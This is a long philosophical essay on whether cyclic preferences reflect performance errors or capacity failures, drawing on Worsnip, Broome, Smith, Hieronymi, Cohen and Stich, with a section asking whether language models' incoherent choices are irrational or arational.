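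Finlay's other condition is a greater threat to transitivity. He thinks nobody could intelligibly challenge a genuine command of pure reason, and Baumann's defence of Fred is an intelligible challenge even if it is mistaken. By Finlay's standard, then, an unrestricted ban on cyclic preferences would not be a command of pure reason, even though people can break it. A ban limited to people who care only about taste, like Baumann's fruit-eater Kurt, would have a better chance of meeting this condition, since Baumann himself accepts that ban.

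### Coherent by and large

Davidson required an agent's attitudes to cohere only by and large, which leaves room for local failures. A surveyor can tell that one measurement is wrong because her other measurements agree, and an interpreter can likewise recognise one confused preference because the agent's other preferences make sense. If the collector has orderly preferences over hundreds of stamps, three preferences that form a circle do not cast doubt on whether she has preferences at all.

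Korsgaard says something similar about ends. A person who always let difficulty or dread distract her would never really will anything, so she has to follow the instrumental principle in general. Finlay objects that if failure is disastrous only when constant, people could reasonably ignore the principle quite often, much as they can skip brushing their teeth now and then. This is a good objection if the need for general coherence is supposed to explain why each lapse is wrong, but here it has to explain only how a lapse is possible. The money pump and Fink's account of attitudes that cannot succeed together are attempts to explain what is wrong with a lapse.

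How much coherence is enough is a harder problem. Counting transitive triples will not settle it, because most triples are transitive even when choices are very disorderly. Suppose an agent strictly prefers one option in every pair. Among 7 options there are 35 triples, and at most 14 of them can be circular. Among 101 options, at most about 26% can be circular, so even the most disorderly agent would be transitive in about 74% of triples, close to the rate for someone tossing coins. A high rate of transitivity is therefore weak evidence of preferences until it rises well above three in four. An interpreter also has to check whether the choices persist, and whether they change in ways that make sense when the options change, as Fred's do when the prices fall.

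The answer may also depend on what the agent is choosing between. Someone can have settled preferences about food but none about abstract sculpture, and choose at random when a guide asks which of two sculptures she likes better. If her choices among the sculptures went in a circle, they would be like the coins', but a circle among her favourite lunches could be a real fault.

### A disposition to revise

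Worsnip proposes a more precise account of how an agent can have attitudes that clash. He holds that a set of attitudes is incoherent when having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one under "full transparency". Full transparency means that the agent knows and consciously believes that she has each attitude, and that she is not deceiving herself or keeping them in separate compartments of her mind. She does not have to recognise that they violate any requirement.

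The philosopher choosing how to spend his Saturday can keep his cyclic preferences because he is not in this condition. Worsnip asks us to imagine him with all three options vividly in mind, sincerely saying that he prefers the article to volunteering, volunteering to television, and television to the article. This would sound like a joke, and Worsnip expects him to feel pressure to resolve the conflict. If he does not, Worsnip concludes that he does not have three overall preferences, only desires that each favour an option in some respect.

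This answers the sceptic while keeping much of Davidson's view. The disposition to revise provides the coherence that having preferences requires. Violations remain possible because people often fail to consider their attitudes together. Worsnip thinks the ideas behind Finlay's argument are largely right, but that Finlay went too far in calling violations impossible.

Clear-eyed akrasia is the obvious difficulty for Worsnip's theory. Akrasia is failing to intend what you believe you ought to do, as when a man thinks he ought to stop smoking but doesn't intend to. Most philosophers think people can do this with full awareness. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that Worsnip must deny either that this happens or that it is structurally irrational. He replies that incoherence comes in degrees. When the disposition to revise is very strong, nobody can hold the attitudes together with full awareness.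 When it is weaker, as in akrasia, something can block it, so a person can be clear-eyed and still somewhat incoherent. This reply seems reasonable, but it weakens the theory, because an agent that leaves its attitudes unchanged may still be disposed to revise them, and an observer needs other evidence to tell whether it is.

People who reject standard logic raise a different problem. A dialetheist thinks that some contradictions are true. She may openly claim to believe both a statement and its negation, and she is not disposed to give either up. Worsnip replies that any theory of belief will imply that some people misdescribe their own beliefs, and that he finds it hard to understand what believing both would amount to. He adds that anyone who finds this easy to understand will not think the dialetheist incoherent. But a critic may well think that she has both beliefs and is incoherent,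 and Worsnip has not shown that this is impossible.

Fred accepts his cyclic preferences much as a dialetheist accepts contradictions. He can put all three comparisons in a table and say that he sees nothing to correct. Worsnip could say that Fred's attitudes are only partial desires, but each one already takes both taste and price into account. Worsnip could instead say that Fred's preferences are not incoherent, which would concede Baumann's point. Or he could say that Fred is disposed to revise his preferences but that Fred's theory about money blocks the disposition. Worsnip's account is compatible with each of these descriptions, so we cannot use it to determine which is correct.

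Fink (2022), in *What (in)coherence is not*, also objects that the account cannot assess some combinations of attitudes and that it counts an agent as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. Long cycles are another problem. Someone may know that she has each of forty preferences without noticing that they form a circle, and it is not clear why knowing about each one would move her to revise any of them. The Saturday example is persuasive partly because a clash between three preferences is easy to see.

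### What this implies about capacity

If Worsnip is right, anyone whose preferences are really cyclic is disposed to revise them once fully aware of them. This favours treating cyclic preferences as performance errors. An agent without that disposition would not have preferences, so its circular choices would be arational rather than irrational. The philosopher Grace Helton defends a related view about belief, on which a mental state is a belief only if the laws of nature allow it to be rationally revised. On her view, a state that could never respond rationally to evidence would not be a belief, and so could not be an irrational one.

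Neither view rules out capacity failures altogether. Worsnip requires a disposition to give up at least one of the clashing attitudes, which is a weaker requirement than the ability to put them all in order. A collector who drops a preference whenever she notices that her preferences form a circle, but soon forms another circle, has the disposition but seems to lack that ability. Another collector would revise her preferences if she saw three comparisons together, but her memory is too poor for her ever to keep all three in mind. She fails to remember and attend, and whether this is also a failure of rational capacity depends on what a capacity is.

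An agent can therefore lack some of the abilities needed to keep its preferences coherent, which is a capacity failure, but it must have some tendency towards coherence to have preferences at all. The more coherence a theory requires for having preferences, the narrower the range of capacity failures it allows.

### Are language models irrational or arational?

The possibility that an agent has no preferences at all is mostly theoretical for people but serious for language models. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether standards of coherence apply to these models, limiting their argument to belief. A model could be arational, like a toaster, which means that standards of rationality don't apply to it. If they do apply, the model is rational if it meets them and irrational if it falls short.

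They set aside a weaker sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, even if it has no beliefs. They ask instead whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and whether coherence is a proper standard for those states. They assume for the sake of argument that models have representations, and ask whether any of these are beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on what a model's states are supposed to do. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant. Pre-training optimizes a model only to predict how text continues, so its internal states work as they should if they help it predict the text, whether or not they are true. This holds even if the model has built up a detailed picture of the world, since a simpler but false picture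 might predict the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only pre-training generally has no beliefs and is arational.

Most people use models that developers have trained further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce higher-rated answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states can acquire the function of being true, and so become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that training on text selected for its truth, or connecting a model to a camera, might have the same effect. They admit that raters can reward only answers they believe are true, and leave open how close a connection to truth belief requires.

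Once truth is the standard, they argue, coherence follows. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model that has them is bound to fall short. The argument extends to degrees of belief. They measure how strongly a model believes a statement by asking whether it is the case, and dividing the probability of an answer that agrees by the total probability of answers that agree or disagree. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.6 in a statement and also 0.6 in its negation. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Whichever of the two is true, the model scores

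(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52.

With 0.5 in each, it would score 0.50 either way. So the incoherent model is less accurate than it could have been, whatever the world is like.

The argument shows at most that the standards apply, and Hofweber and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a model meets them. A model tuned for truthfulness was first trained on a huge body of contradictory text. When its answers conflict, it may be failing to be coherent or accurately reproducing its training data. In related work, they trained a new model on partly synthetic text whose coherence they could control, and its probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. They take this as largely favourable evidence that standards of rationality have some effect on models, but a model that only learned its data would presumably show the same pattern.

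### From belief to preference

To extend this argument to preferences, someone would have to identify a standard that plays the role that truth plays for beliefs. This is easiest for models that act as judges, such as those that *LFQA-HP-1M* tested on pairs of written answers. If developers train a model to pick the better of two answers, each verdict is correct only if the answer it favours is better. If "better" means having more of a single quality, Fink's argument about preferences that rest on a single property applies, and a judge with circular verdicts must be wrong about at least one pair. This in effect treats the judge's preferences as beliefs about quality.

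The argument is harder to extend to GPT-OSS 20B's circular choices about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Training could have set a standard for these choices if raters rewarded some answers to such dilemmas over others. If it did not, the choices may be by-products of predicting text, in which case no one can criticise them for being circular. The same model could therefore be irrational when it judges essays but arational when it answers these dilemmas.

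Even where a standard exists, it may not require transitivity. Hofweber and colleagues say beliefs should be consistent because the world they aim to represent contains no contradictions. Nothing similar guarantees that preferences should form a ranking when several qualities matter, which is why Baumann can defend Fred. A defender of transitivity would have to appeal to the model's role in making decisions. A model that chooses on someone's behalf needs to pick one of all the available options, and circular preferences would leave it in the same position as Mr. S.

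The model must also have preferences, and a tendency to answer "A" is not enough. An interpretationist would look for a wider pattern, such as choices that persist when the wording changes and fit with what the model does in other tasks. Goldstein argues that models fall below the coherence needed for desires, which would make their cyclic choices arational. Worsnip's account also requires the model to tend to revise its choices once it has all of them in view. The runaway-car cycle that Chawla and colleagues reported is compatible with either irrational preferences or no preferences at all.

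## Does the charge of irrationality presuppose that the agent could comply?

If nobody can be required to do what they cannot do, an agent that has cyclic preferences because of a capacity failure breaks no requirement, so those preferences are not irrational. Every irrational preference cycle would then be a performance error by definition, and there would be no need to investigate which kind of failure caused it. Whether this argument works depends on what people mean when they call a cycle irrational.

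Suppose a shop lets customers taste Brie, Cheddar and Gouda two at a time and asks which they prefer. Ruth normally has firm tastes in cheese, but after a double shift she picks Brie over Cheddar, Cheddar over Gouda, and Gouda over Brie. Martin makes the same three choices. A brain injury left him able to taste and describe each cheese but permanently unable to compare similar options reliably. He can still make easy comparisons, such as fresh cheese against mouldy cheese. A device on the counter flips a coin for each pair, lights up a sign such as "I prefer Brie" to match the result, and happens to produce the same cycle. Ruth and Martin care only about taste, so even Baumann, who defends some cycles, would call theirs irrational.

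### Evaluation, direction and blame

Someone who calls Ruth's preferences irrational may be evaluating them, directing her to change them, or blaming her for having them. A teacher who marks a sum wrong has evaluated it, even if she doesn't tell the pupil to redo it or blame the pupil for the mistake.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" best fits uses of "ought" that tell people what to do, since there is no point in telling them to do the impossible. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends it as a conceptual truth that agents are obliged at any time to do only what they then have the ability and opportunity to do. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, which in turn correspond to actions open to the agent. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, interpret "can" as "it is feasible that".

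"Ought" may imply "can" without presupposing it. A presupposition normally survives negation. For example, "She has stopped smoking" and "She hasn't stopped smoking" both suggest that she used to smoke. But "Martin isn't obliged to sort out his preferences" does not suggest that he can, and his inability may be why he isn't obliged. *‘Ought Implies Can’* uses this negation test, among others, to argue that "ought" does not presuppose "can".

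John Broome's account in *Rationality* shows that evaluation does not need the principle. Broome treats rationality as a source of requirements, much like law or convention. A person is fully rational if she satisfies every requirement of rationality that she is under. She is more rational in one state than in another if she satisfies all the same requirements and others as well, or if those she satisfies are more important taken together. She is irrational if her state is low enough in this ordering, and Broome leaves "low enough" vague. None of these definitions mentions ability. If transitivity is a requirement, Ruth and Martin both violate it and are less than fully rational, though one cycle about cheese hardly makes either of them an irrational person. The device is exempt because Broome takes a person's rationality to be a property of their mind.

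Broome rejects requirements that ask too much. Most people believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, which makes their beliefs inconsistent as a whole, and he thinks it would be implausibly demanding to forbid this. A critic could argue on similar grounds that Martin is not under the requirement. But Broome's point limits what rationality requires of everyone, and does not exempt one person from a requirement that most people can meet.

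Broome also separates what rationality requires from what people have reason to do. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he looks for an argument that a requirement of rationality gives people a reason to comply, and finds none satisfactory. If he is right, a principle that limits people's reasons to what they can do does not limit what rationality requires of them.

A person may even be more rational overall for violating a requirement. Broome's example is Huck Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but does not intend to. Huck violates the requirement to intend what he believes he ought to do, but intending to hand Jim over might conflict with many of his deeper moral beliefs. Martin would be in a similar position if every attempt to repair one cycle produced two more.

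Telling Martin to change his preferences is harder to justify than judging them irrational. Suppose he cannot change his preferences for Brie over Cheddar and for Cheddar over Gouda, but can change his preference for Gouda over Brie. Telling him to break the cycle then means telling him to give up that last preference, even if Gouda is the cheese he enjoys most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument of this form by Kieran Setiya, using the example of a woman who cannot stop believing that she ought to extinguish all human life. If she has a reason to make her intentions match that belief, she seems to have a reason to intend to do so. Michael Bratman replies that the general reason to be coherent does not apply when a person cannot change the attitudes in question. His reply makes the directive depend on ability, but it does not affect the judgment that the preferences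 are irrational.

Philosophers disagree most about blame. Michael Smith, in *Rational Capacities* (2003), says we ordinarily suppose that people who have a capacity and fail to exercise it are responsible for the failure, while people who lack it are not. Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, doubts that inability always excuses. She accepts that moral demands apply only to creatures with very general abilities, such as forming and revising beliefs, and that demands might reasonably allow for typical human weaknesses, just as a hymn should stay within the range of an average congregation. But demands need not be adjusted to each person's abilities. A man who is too self-absorbed to notice other people's interests may deserve their resentment even if he can't do better.

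Hieronymi's argument concerns how people treat one another, which is not at stake in choosing cheese. Few people would blame Ruth or Martin, so blame is a poor guide to whether their preferences are irrational, and the shortcut fails. Martin's injury may exempt him from instructions to put his preferences in order, and from blame for not doing so, but his preferences can still fall short of a standard.

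### Which sense of "can"?

Some philosophers take the charge of irrationality to mean more than this. Ralph Wedgwood holds that to think rationally is to think as one should. In a post on OUPblog, he considers the objection that people sometimes can't help thinking irrationally, in which case it seems false that they should think otherwise. He keeps the principle that "should" implies "can" and replies that "can" has many senses. An optician who asks whether you can read the letters is asking about your abilities, but someone who says that accidents can happen means only that they are possible. Martin may be unable to order his preferences in the optician's sense of "can" but able to in a weaker sense. In *Rational 'ought' implies 'can'* (2013), Wedgwood adds that the "ought" of rationality concerns an agent's beliefs, intentions and reasoning at a given time, not the agent's actions.

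The weaker sense of "can" has to apply to Martin without becoming trivial. If it requires only that his preferences could fall into order, it also applies to the device, whose coin tosses usually produce a transitive pattern. Gardner, in *Reasons and Abilities*, lists some narrower readings: what a person can do as things stand, what they could do if their will were not weak, and what is humanly possible even if they could never do it themselves. With an effort of will, Ruth could probably sort out her preferences even tonight. Martin's will is not the problem, so he "can" comply only on the last reading. Telling him that he should have orderly preferences would then mean roughly that a properly functioning human being would have them, which is much closer to an evaluation than to advice.

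*Normativism defended* (Wedgwood 2007) offers a more definite answer. It holds that anyone who possesses a concept must be disposed to conform to basic requirements of rationality. When people are irrational, they have this disposition but do not manifest it, because of interfering factors or abnormal conditions. If transitivity is one of the basic requirements, Ruth and Martin are both disposed to satisfy it, but something interferes. The device has no concepts and no such disposition. This view partly explains what the weaker "can" means, but it may make every capacity failure a performance error, since a lifelong injury would count as interference just as one night's tiredness does.

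### Agents need time

Even an agent in perfect working order cannot be coherent at every moment. Suppose Ruth, well rested, prefers Brie to Cheddar, Cheddar to Gouda, and Brie to Gouda. She tries the Gouda again and now likes it better than the Brie. For a second or two, until she reconsiders how the Gouda compares with the Cheddar, her preferences form a cycle.

Podgorski (2017) uses "rational delay" to mean the lag between gaining new reasons and fully responding to them. He argues that a limited agent can lag in this way without being irrational, which undermines requirements that demand coherence at every moment. The natural remedy is to add a grace period to these requirements, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the acceptable delay seems to depend on the circumstances and the individual's abilities, so a general rule is hard to state. Podgorski concludes that the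 basic norms of rationality apply to processes such as deliberation, not to states such as belief and intention.

On this view, Ruth does nothing wrong during those two seconds as long as she is revising her preferences properly. But after her double shift she gave three snap answers and stopped there, and we can criticise that way of making up her mind. We can also criticise Martin's way of comparing cheeses, which goes wrong however long he deliberates. The device does not deliberate, so the norms do not apply to it.

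One reply is that a way of revising attitudes is rational only because it tends to make them coherent, so coherence is still the underlying standard. A defender of this reply can use Broome's ordering to say that Ruth is briefly less than fully rational but not irrational. That seems acceptable as an evaluation, but it would be absurd as a directive, because nobody can obey an instruction to become coherent instantly.

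Delay also makes it hard to tell whether an agent is slow or unable. If Martin could rank three cheeses given a month, he might lack the capacity, or he might have it and need a month to use it. A diagnosis therefore has to specify how much time the agent gets.

### Bad dispositions

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it is a mistake to locate irrationality in the clash between attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts her among the philosophers who believe that every general requirement against a combination of attitudes has counterexamples. For example, a man may have two contradictory beliefs but be in no position to know that he has one of them. He does not seem blatantly irrational, since he would find no contradiction however carefully he surveyed his beliefs. Conversely, a woman may believe that a newspaper has reported something and see no reason at all to distrust the report,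 but still not believe what it says. She seems clearly irrational, although she breaks none of the familiar requirements of coherence.

Lasonen-Aarnio explains such judgements by the dispositions that people manifest. She imagines an employer who secretly puts an applicant for a lifeguard's job into a realistic simulation. The applicant sees a swimmer showing signs of drowning and does nothing. Nobody was in danger, so he had no real reason to jump in. But no human being could be disposed to respond to real drownings and not to perfect simulations, so whatever stopped him from acting would also stop him when someone was really drowning. He has failed the test even if he was having an exceptionally bad day. Similarly, a person who believes she ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it manifests a disposition to ignore her own conclusions. That disposition is bad even if this conclusion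 was wrong, because it will also lead her to ignore correct ones.

Lasonen-Aarnio focuses on beliefs and intentions, but her approach extends fairly naturally to preferences. A customer who cares only about taste does well if she takes home the cheese she enjoys most. Ruth went with whatever struck her last in each pair, and a disposition to choose that way will often leave her with a cheese she enjoys less. Martin's comparisons have the same effect. Both manifest bad dispositions, though Ruth's may be gone by the next morning. The account covers only responses that we can attribute to an agent, so it doesn't apply to the device.

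Ability still matters for Lasonen-Aarnio, but only in setting the standard, which depends on what dispositions are feasible for beings like us. Since most people can learn to compare cheeses, Martin's injury does not lower the standard for him. Her account also handles long cycles well, whereas they were a problem for Worsnip. She thinks a failure is more blatant when the reason the person ignores is more conspicuous, and a clash among forty preferences is easy to miss.

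One weakness is that the verdict depends on how broadly we describe the disposition. We can accurately describe what Ruth did at the counter either as an occasional failure of a good disposition for comparing cheeses, or as the result of a bad disposition for comparing cheeses after sixteen hours on her feet.

### Having a capacity and not using it

On Lasonen-Aarnio's account, Ruth and Martin are both open to criticism, so the account does not separate a slip from an inability. To separate them, we need to know what it is to have a capacity without using it. Smith describes John, who is in the middle of a philosophical argument when someone asks him a question he fails to answer. In one version, John goes home, reads some papers and learns the answer. In another, the answer comes to him on the drive home, and he is dismayed to have missed something so obvious. Smith calls the first man Ignorant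 John and the second Blanking John. He thinks only Blanking John could have answered when asked, and tries to explain what makes this true.

As Hieronymi recounts, Smith considers whether it takes a smaller change to the actual situation to get the right answer from Blanking John than from Ignorant John. But suppose Blanking John blanked because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain. Removing the scientist might be a bigger change than removing Ignorant John's ignorance, yet only Blanking John has the capacity to answer. Considering only changes inside their brains does not help either. The answer comes to Fluky John in a flash, and he has no idea why. A tiny change in Ignorant John's brain might have given him a flash like that, but it would not show that he had the capacity to answer.

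Smith concludes that someone with a capacity would succeed across a range of nearby possibilities, not just one. Blanking John would also have answered if the question had come a minute later, been worded differently, or had slightly different content. Ignorant John and Fluky John would have failed in these situations. Smith adds that a common underlying structure must explain the successes. A man with a separate, unconnected mechanism for each wording of each question would lack the capacity even if he always answered correctly.

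The same test applies at the cheese counter. If the shop had offered the cheeses in a different order, brought out three others, or asked the next morning, Ruth would nearly always have given answers that form a ranking, and her settled tastes would explain why, so she has the capacity. If Martin's comparisons are close to random, he does not meet Smith's requirement of a common structure, because no stable tastes connect his answers, just as nothing connects one coin toss with the next. His answers would still form a ranking about three times in four, as the device's would, so someone who counted only successes might wrongly credit both with a capacity that occasionally lapses.

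Smith also considers a woman who drinks recklessly because she wrongly believes that another drink is worth the risk to her obligations. She may be capable of judging this correctly if we set her emotions aside, but get it wrong in nearly every similar situation once we take her self-hatred into account. In that case, Smith attributes her mistake to the self-hatred rather than to a failure to exercise her capacity, and thinks we should not blame her. By the same reasoning, we should excuse Ruth if she would produce cycles in nearly every comparison she made while this tired. But she would still have the capacity, so her cycle would still be a performance error even if we excused her for it.

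Hieronymi allows that Smith may have correctly described the difference between the two Johns, but denies that this difference settles who is to blame. Suppose someone has a heart attack, although the structure of her cardiovascular system would have kept her healthy in most similar situations. In Smith's sense she had the capacity not to have the attack, but this does not show that avoiding it was up to her. Hieronymi also thinks that an offensive belief matters less if it was a slip that would not have happened in most similar situations. If that also holds for preferences, a performance error is a less serious failing than a capacity failure, even though the agent was capable of avoiding the error.

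### Masked abilities

Ruth has the general ability to rank cheeses, but this does not mean that she can easily do it tonight. Vranas's distinction between ability and opportunity helps with some cases of this kind. A pianist on a desert island with no piano still has the ability to play but lacks the opportunity. Ruth has the opportunity, since the three cheeses are in front of her, and the obstacle is her own tiredness.

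Her tiredness is more like what philosophers call a mask, something that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A glass packed in foam, for example, is still fragile. Masks can last a long time, which is a problem for anyone who identifies capacities by counting successes in nearby situations. If Ruth worked double shifts every day for years, she would fail in most situations close to her actual one, just as a glass that never left its packaging would survive most falls. Smith tries to avoid this problem by considering only the relevant properties of the agent's brain. But tiredness is a state of the brain too, so someone has to decide that it is not relevant.

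Martin's injury may have destroyed his ability to compare options, or only masked it. If it destroyed the tissue he used to compare them, the ability is gone. If the tissue is intact but fluid is pressing on it, an operation might bring back his old tastes overnight, without his having to learn anything. In that case, he would have had the ability all along, even though the injury masked it for years.

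In *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, Vranas discusses a nephew who can never feel gratitude because of an irreversible biochemical imbalance. It is hard to see what it would add to say that he still has the capacity for gratitude and the imbalance merely interferes with it, if nothing could ever correct the imbalance. The same question arises for Wedgwood's account of irrationality as interference, which needs some limit on what counts as interference if it is to leave room for capacity failures.

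### Evidence of a performance error

These accounts suggest four signs of a performance error, though all four can mislead: success in most similar situations, correction once someone points out the clash, improvement with more time or attention, and an identifiable interfering cause.

On Smith's view, success in most similar situations is the most direct evidence of a capacity, because having the capacity largely consists in such success. But an observer has to decide which situations are similar, and allow for luck. A device that answers by flipping coins has about a 6% chance of giving transitive answers for ten separate sets of three cheeses, and about a 0.3% chance for twenty. Even a long run of success could come from unconnected mechanisms, as with the man who has a separate mechanism for each question. Frequent failure doesn't rule out a performance error either, because something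 may mask the capacity every time.

Correction matters because reasoning is one way that people restore coherence. Broome observes that unconscious processes keep most of our attitudes in order, and that we can reason when those processes fail. Someone who intends to visit Venice and believes he must buy a ticket, but does not yet intend to buy one, can form that intention by reasoning. Ruth might similarly see her three answers side by side and put Gouda last. However, people also change their answers to please a questioner who looks doubtful. To check for this, the questioner can query answers that already form a ranking and see whether the person changes those too. Martin might correct one cycle and produce another a minute later, and an engineer could wire the device to toss again whenever it registered a cycle. A correction is therefore better evidence if it lasts and carries over to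 new choices. A refusal to correct is also ambiguous. Baumann's hungry diner Fred, for example, refuses because he sees nothing wrong with his preferences.

If Ruth's answers become orderly when she slows down, she probably had the capacity when she answered in a hurry. But extra time can also give an agent a new capacity. Ignorant John answered correctly only after reading the papers that taught him the answer. Martin might learn to write down a score for each cheese and consult the list before choosing. His choices would then be orderly, but it is debatable whether the ability belongs to him or to him and his list together. Researchers may likewise ask whether a language model that succeeds only with written intermediate steps had the capability without them. If the interference continues, failure to improve is weak evidence of incapacity, since an exhausted person may do no better with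 another ten minutes.

The search for an interfering cause fits Wedgwood's view that irrationality occurs when something prevents a disposition from showing. But every cycle has some cause. Ruth's tiredness explains her choices and Martin's injury explains his, and we can call one of these causes interference only if we already think that the capacity is still there. Failing to find a cause also proves little. Smith thinks that explanations of a failure to exercise a capacity eventually reach a point where the person simply blanked, and that only brain science could explain more.

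Removing the suspected cause is a better test than identifying it. If Ruth sleeps well and ranks the cheeses consistently the next day, in whatever order the shop presents them, her tiredness was probably masking an ability she had all along. Martin's recovery after an operation would be harder to interpret, because the surgeon might have restored an ability he had lost or removed something that was masking it.

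## Can experiments show that people lack the competence to be rational?

In the 1970s, psychologists began to report that people break basic rules of logic and probability on a wide range of problems. If those people could not have followed the rules, the psychologists had found a widespread capacity failure. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (2008) argued that no experiment could show such a failure. Most of the dispute concerns reasoning rather than preference, but the arguments also apply to preference cycles, and some later experiments tested transitivity directly.

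### Two problems that most people get wrong

In Peter Wason's selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) reports that five out of 128 university students solved a problem of this form. Many who had left out a card still insisted that they had not needed it, even after they uncovered it and saw that it broke the rule. But when the cards were envelopes and the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people got the answer right.

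Another problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more likely. But *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher 1999) reports that 89% of people with no background in statistics ranked the longer description as more likely, as did 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science.

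### Cohen's argument

Cohen found something paradoxical in the gloomy reading of such results, since the students who do badly in these experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. As Stich reconstructs it, his argument has five steps:

1. The evidence for any standard of reasoning is people's intuitions, meaning their untutored inclinations to judge particular inferences right or wrong.
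2. Theorists justify a standard by finding the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions. They can tolerate a few exceptions, just as physicists tolerate exceptions to the ideal gas law.
3. People's intuitions also express a competence, an ability to judge such cases that works uniformly in ideal conditions and often in others. To describe it, a psychologist must look for the simplest set of principles that fits most of the same intuitions.
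4. The theorist and the psychologist therefore arrive at the same principles, so the competence of normal people matches the correct standard.
5. When normal people reason badly, something such as inattention or limited memory must have interfered with their competence.

This view allows that people make mistakes as often as the psychologists say. Those mistakes would not show that people lack the competence to be rational, just as slips of the tongue do not show that a speaker has a defective grammar.

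The same argument applies to preferences. If most people's intuitions support transitivity, it is a correct standard and part of their competence, so their cyclic preferences are performance errors. If most people instead saw nothing wrong with the preferences of Fred, Baumann's hungry diner, theorists would have to revise the standard, and Fred would have made no error. Either way, the argument rules out a widespread capacity failure. But it covers only the people whose intuitions set the standard, and not Martin, whose brain injury left him unable to compare similar cheeses reliably.

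### Stich's reply

Stich uses the comparison with language to argue that competence in reasoning could vary between people. French and Korean speakers have very different linguistic competences, and those of an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter also differ, though less. Cohen assumes that everyone has the same competence in reasoning, but Stich finds no support for this beyond a brief suggestion that it may be innate. Whether people differ in reasoning competence is an empirical question, and Stich thinks the experiments make it very plausible that they do.

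Such differences raise no problem in language, because nobody asks whether French is more correct than Korean, but in reasoning they would leave Cohen with several standards and no way to choose between them. If he said that each person's competence is right for that person, he would have to accept a stupid inference whenever it followed the reasoner's own rules. He could side with the majority, but there may be no majority, or it may endorse a bad rule.

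Stich's example is regression to the mean. An extreme result, such as the best mark in a class, is usually partly due to luck, so the same student's next mark will probably be closer to the average. Many well-educated people find such inferences highly counterintuitive, at least at first, and Stich thinks most people very likely ignore regression when they make predictions. A theory that faithfully systematised their intuitions would therefore endorse this mistake.

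Cohen's best answer is already in his original argument. He held that if people had a different competence, that would be evidence for a different standard. Anyone who says that most people reason badly must rely on somebody's intuitions. Cohen could add that probability theory rests on intuitions about simple cases, and that ordinary people share them. If a teacher can build on their intuitions about coin tosses to explain regression, perhaps they already had the right competence and had not applied it.

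This answer is weaker against Stich than against a critic who claimed to do without intuitions. He proposes to judge reasoning by the principles that experts accept after reflection, which changes only whose intuitions count. Teaching may also give students an ability they lacked, rather than reveal one they had. So Stich is right on the main point that whether people share one competence, and whether it is a good one, depends on facts that experiments can help to establish. But his appeal to experts is less useful for transitivity than for statistics, because experts on preference disagree about whether all cycles are irrational, as Gustafsson thinks and Baumann does not.

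### What "competence" means to the pessimists

Samuels and colleagues use "pessimistic interpretation" for the view that people lack the competence to solve problems like the Linda problem. "Competence" here has Chomsky's sense of an internalised system of rules, in this case a "psycho-logic" of rules for drawing inferences that people use unconsciously.

A person makes a performance error when something like tiredness or distraction leads her to an inference that her own psycho-logic does not allow. She makes a competence error when she follows her psycho-logic and its rules are bad. On the pessimistic interpretation, people who misjudge Linda have no access to the relevant rule of probability and rely on heuristics, simple rules that often give the right answer. In this case, they judge how well Linda matches a stereotype. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein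 wrote in 1976 that people seem to "lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks". Samuels and colleagues are unsure whether Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who devised the Linda problem, would make so strong a claim.

Heuristics can also produce circular choices. A shopper whose rule is to ignore small price differences and respond to large ones will choose as Fred does, even when she applies the rule correctly. Tversky explained some circular choices between gambles in a similar way in 1969.

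But a competence error in this sense need not be a capacity failure. The shopper has no internal rule that keeps her preferences in order, yet she might be able to order them if she wrote down her choices and thought about them. The people who solved the envelope problem also had some ability that the version with vowels and even numbers did not bring out. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that people have specialised mental mechanisms for problems their ancestors often faced, such as spotting cheats, and reason well when a problem suits one of them. If so, the pessimists have underestimated people, though perhaps not by much. Smith's account of capacities requires a common structure behind a person's successes, so someone who can reason only about cheats does not have a general capacity to test rules.

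### Do the same people keep making mistakes?

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West made the question empirical in 2000. They defined a performance error narrowly, as a momentary lapse of attention or memory that would not usually recur if the person took the test again. If all errors were like this, they would occur at random, so someone who got one problem wrong would be no more likely than anyone else to get the next one wrong, and people with greater cognitive ability would do no better.

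Stanovich and West tested this in two experiments, with about 180 and about 530 university students. In one task, students judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises when logic and common sense conflicted, as in "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk", which is valid but hard to believe. The researchers compared the results with students' total scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test.

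| Task | Correlation with SAT, first experiment | Correlation with SAT, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judging logic apart from believability | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Selection task | 0.39 | not used |
| Trusting a large survey over one vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Judging arguments apart from one's own opinions | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Detecting whether two things vary together | not used | 0.24 |
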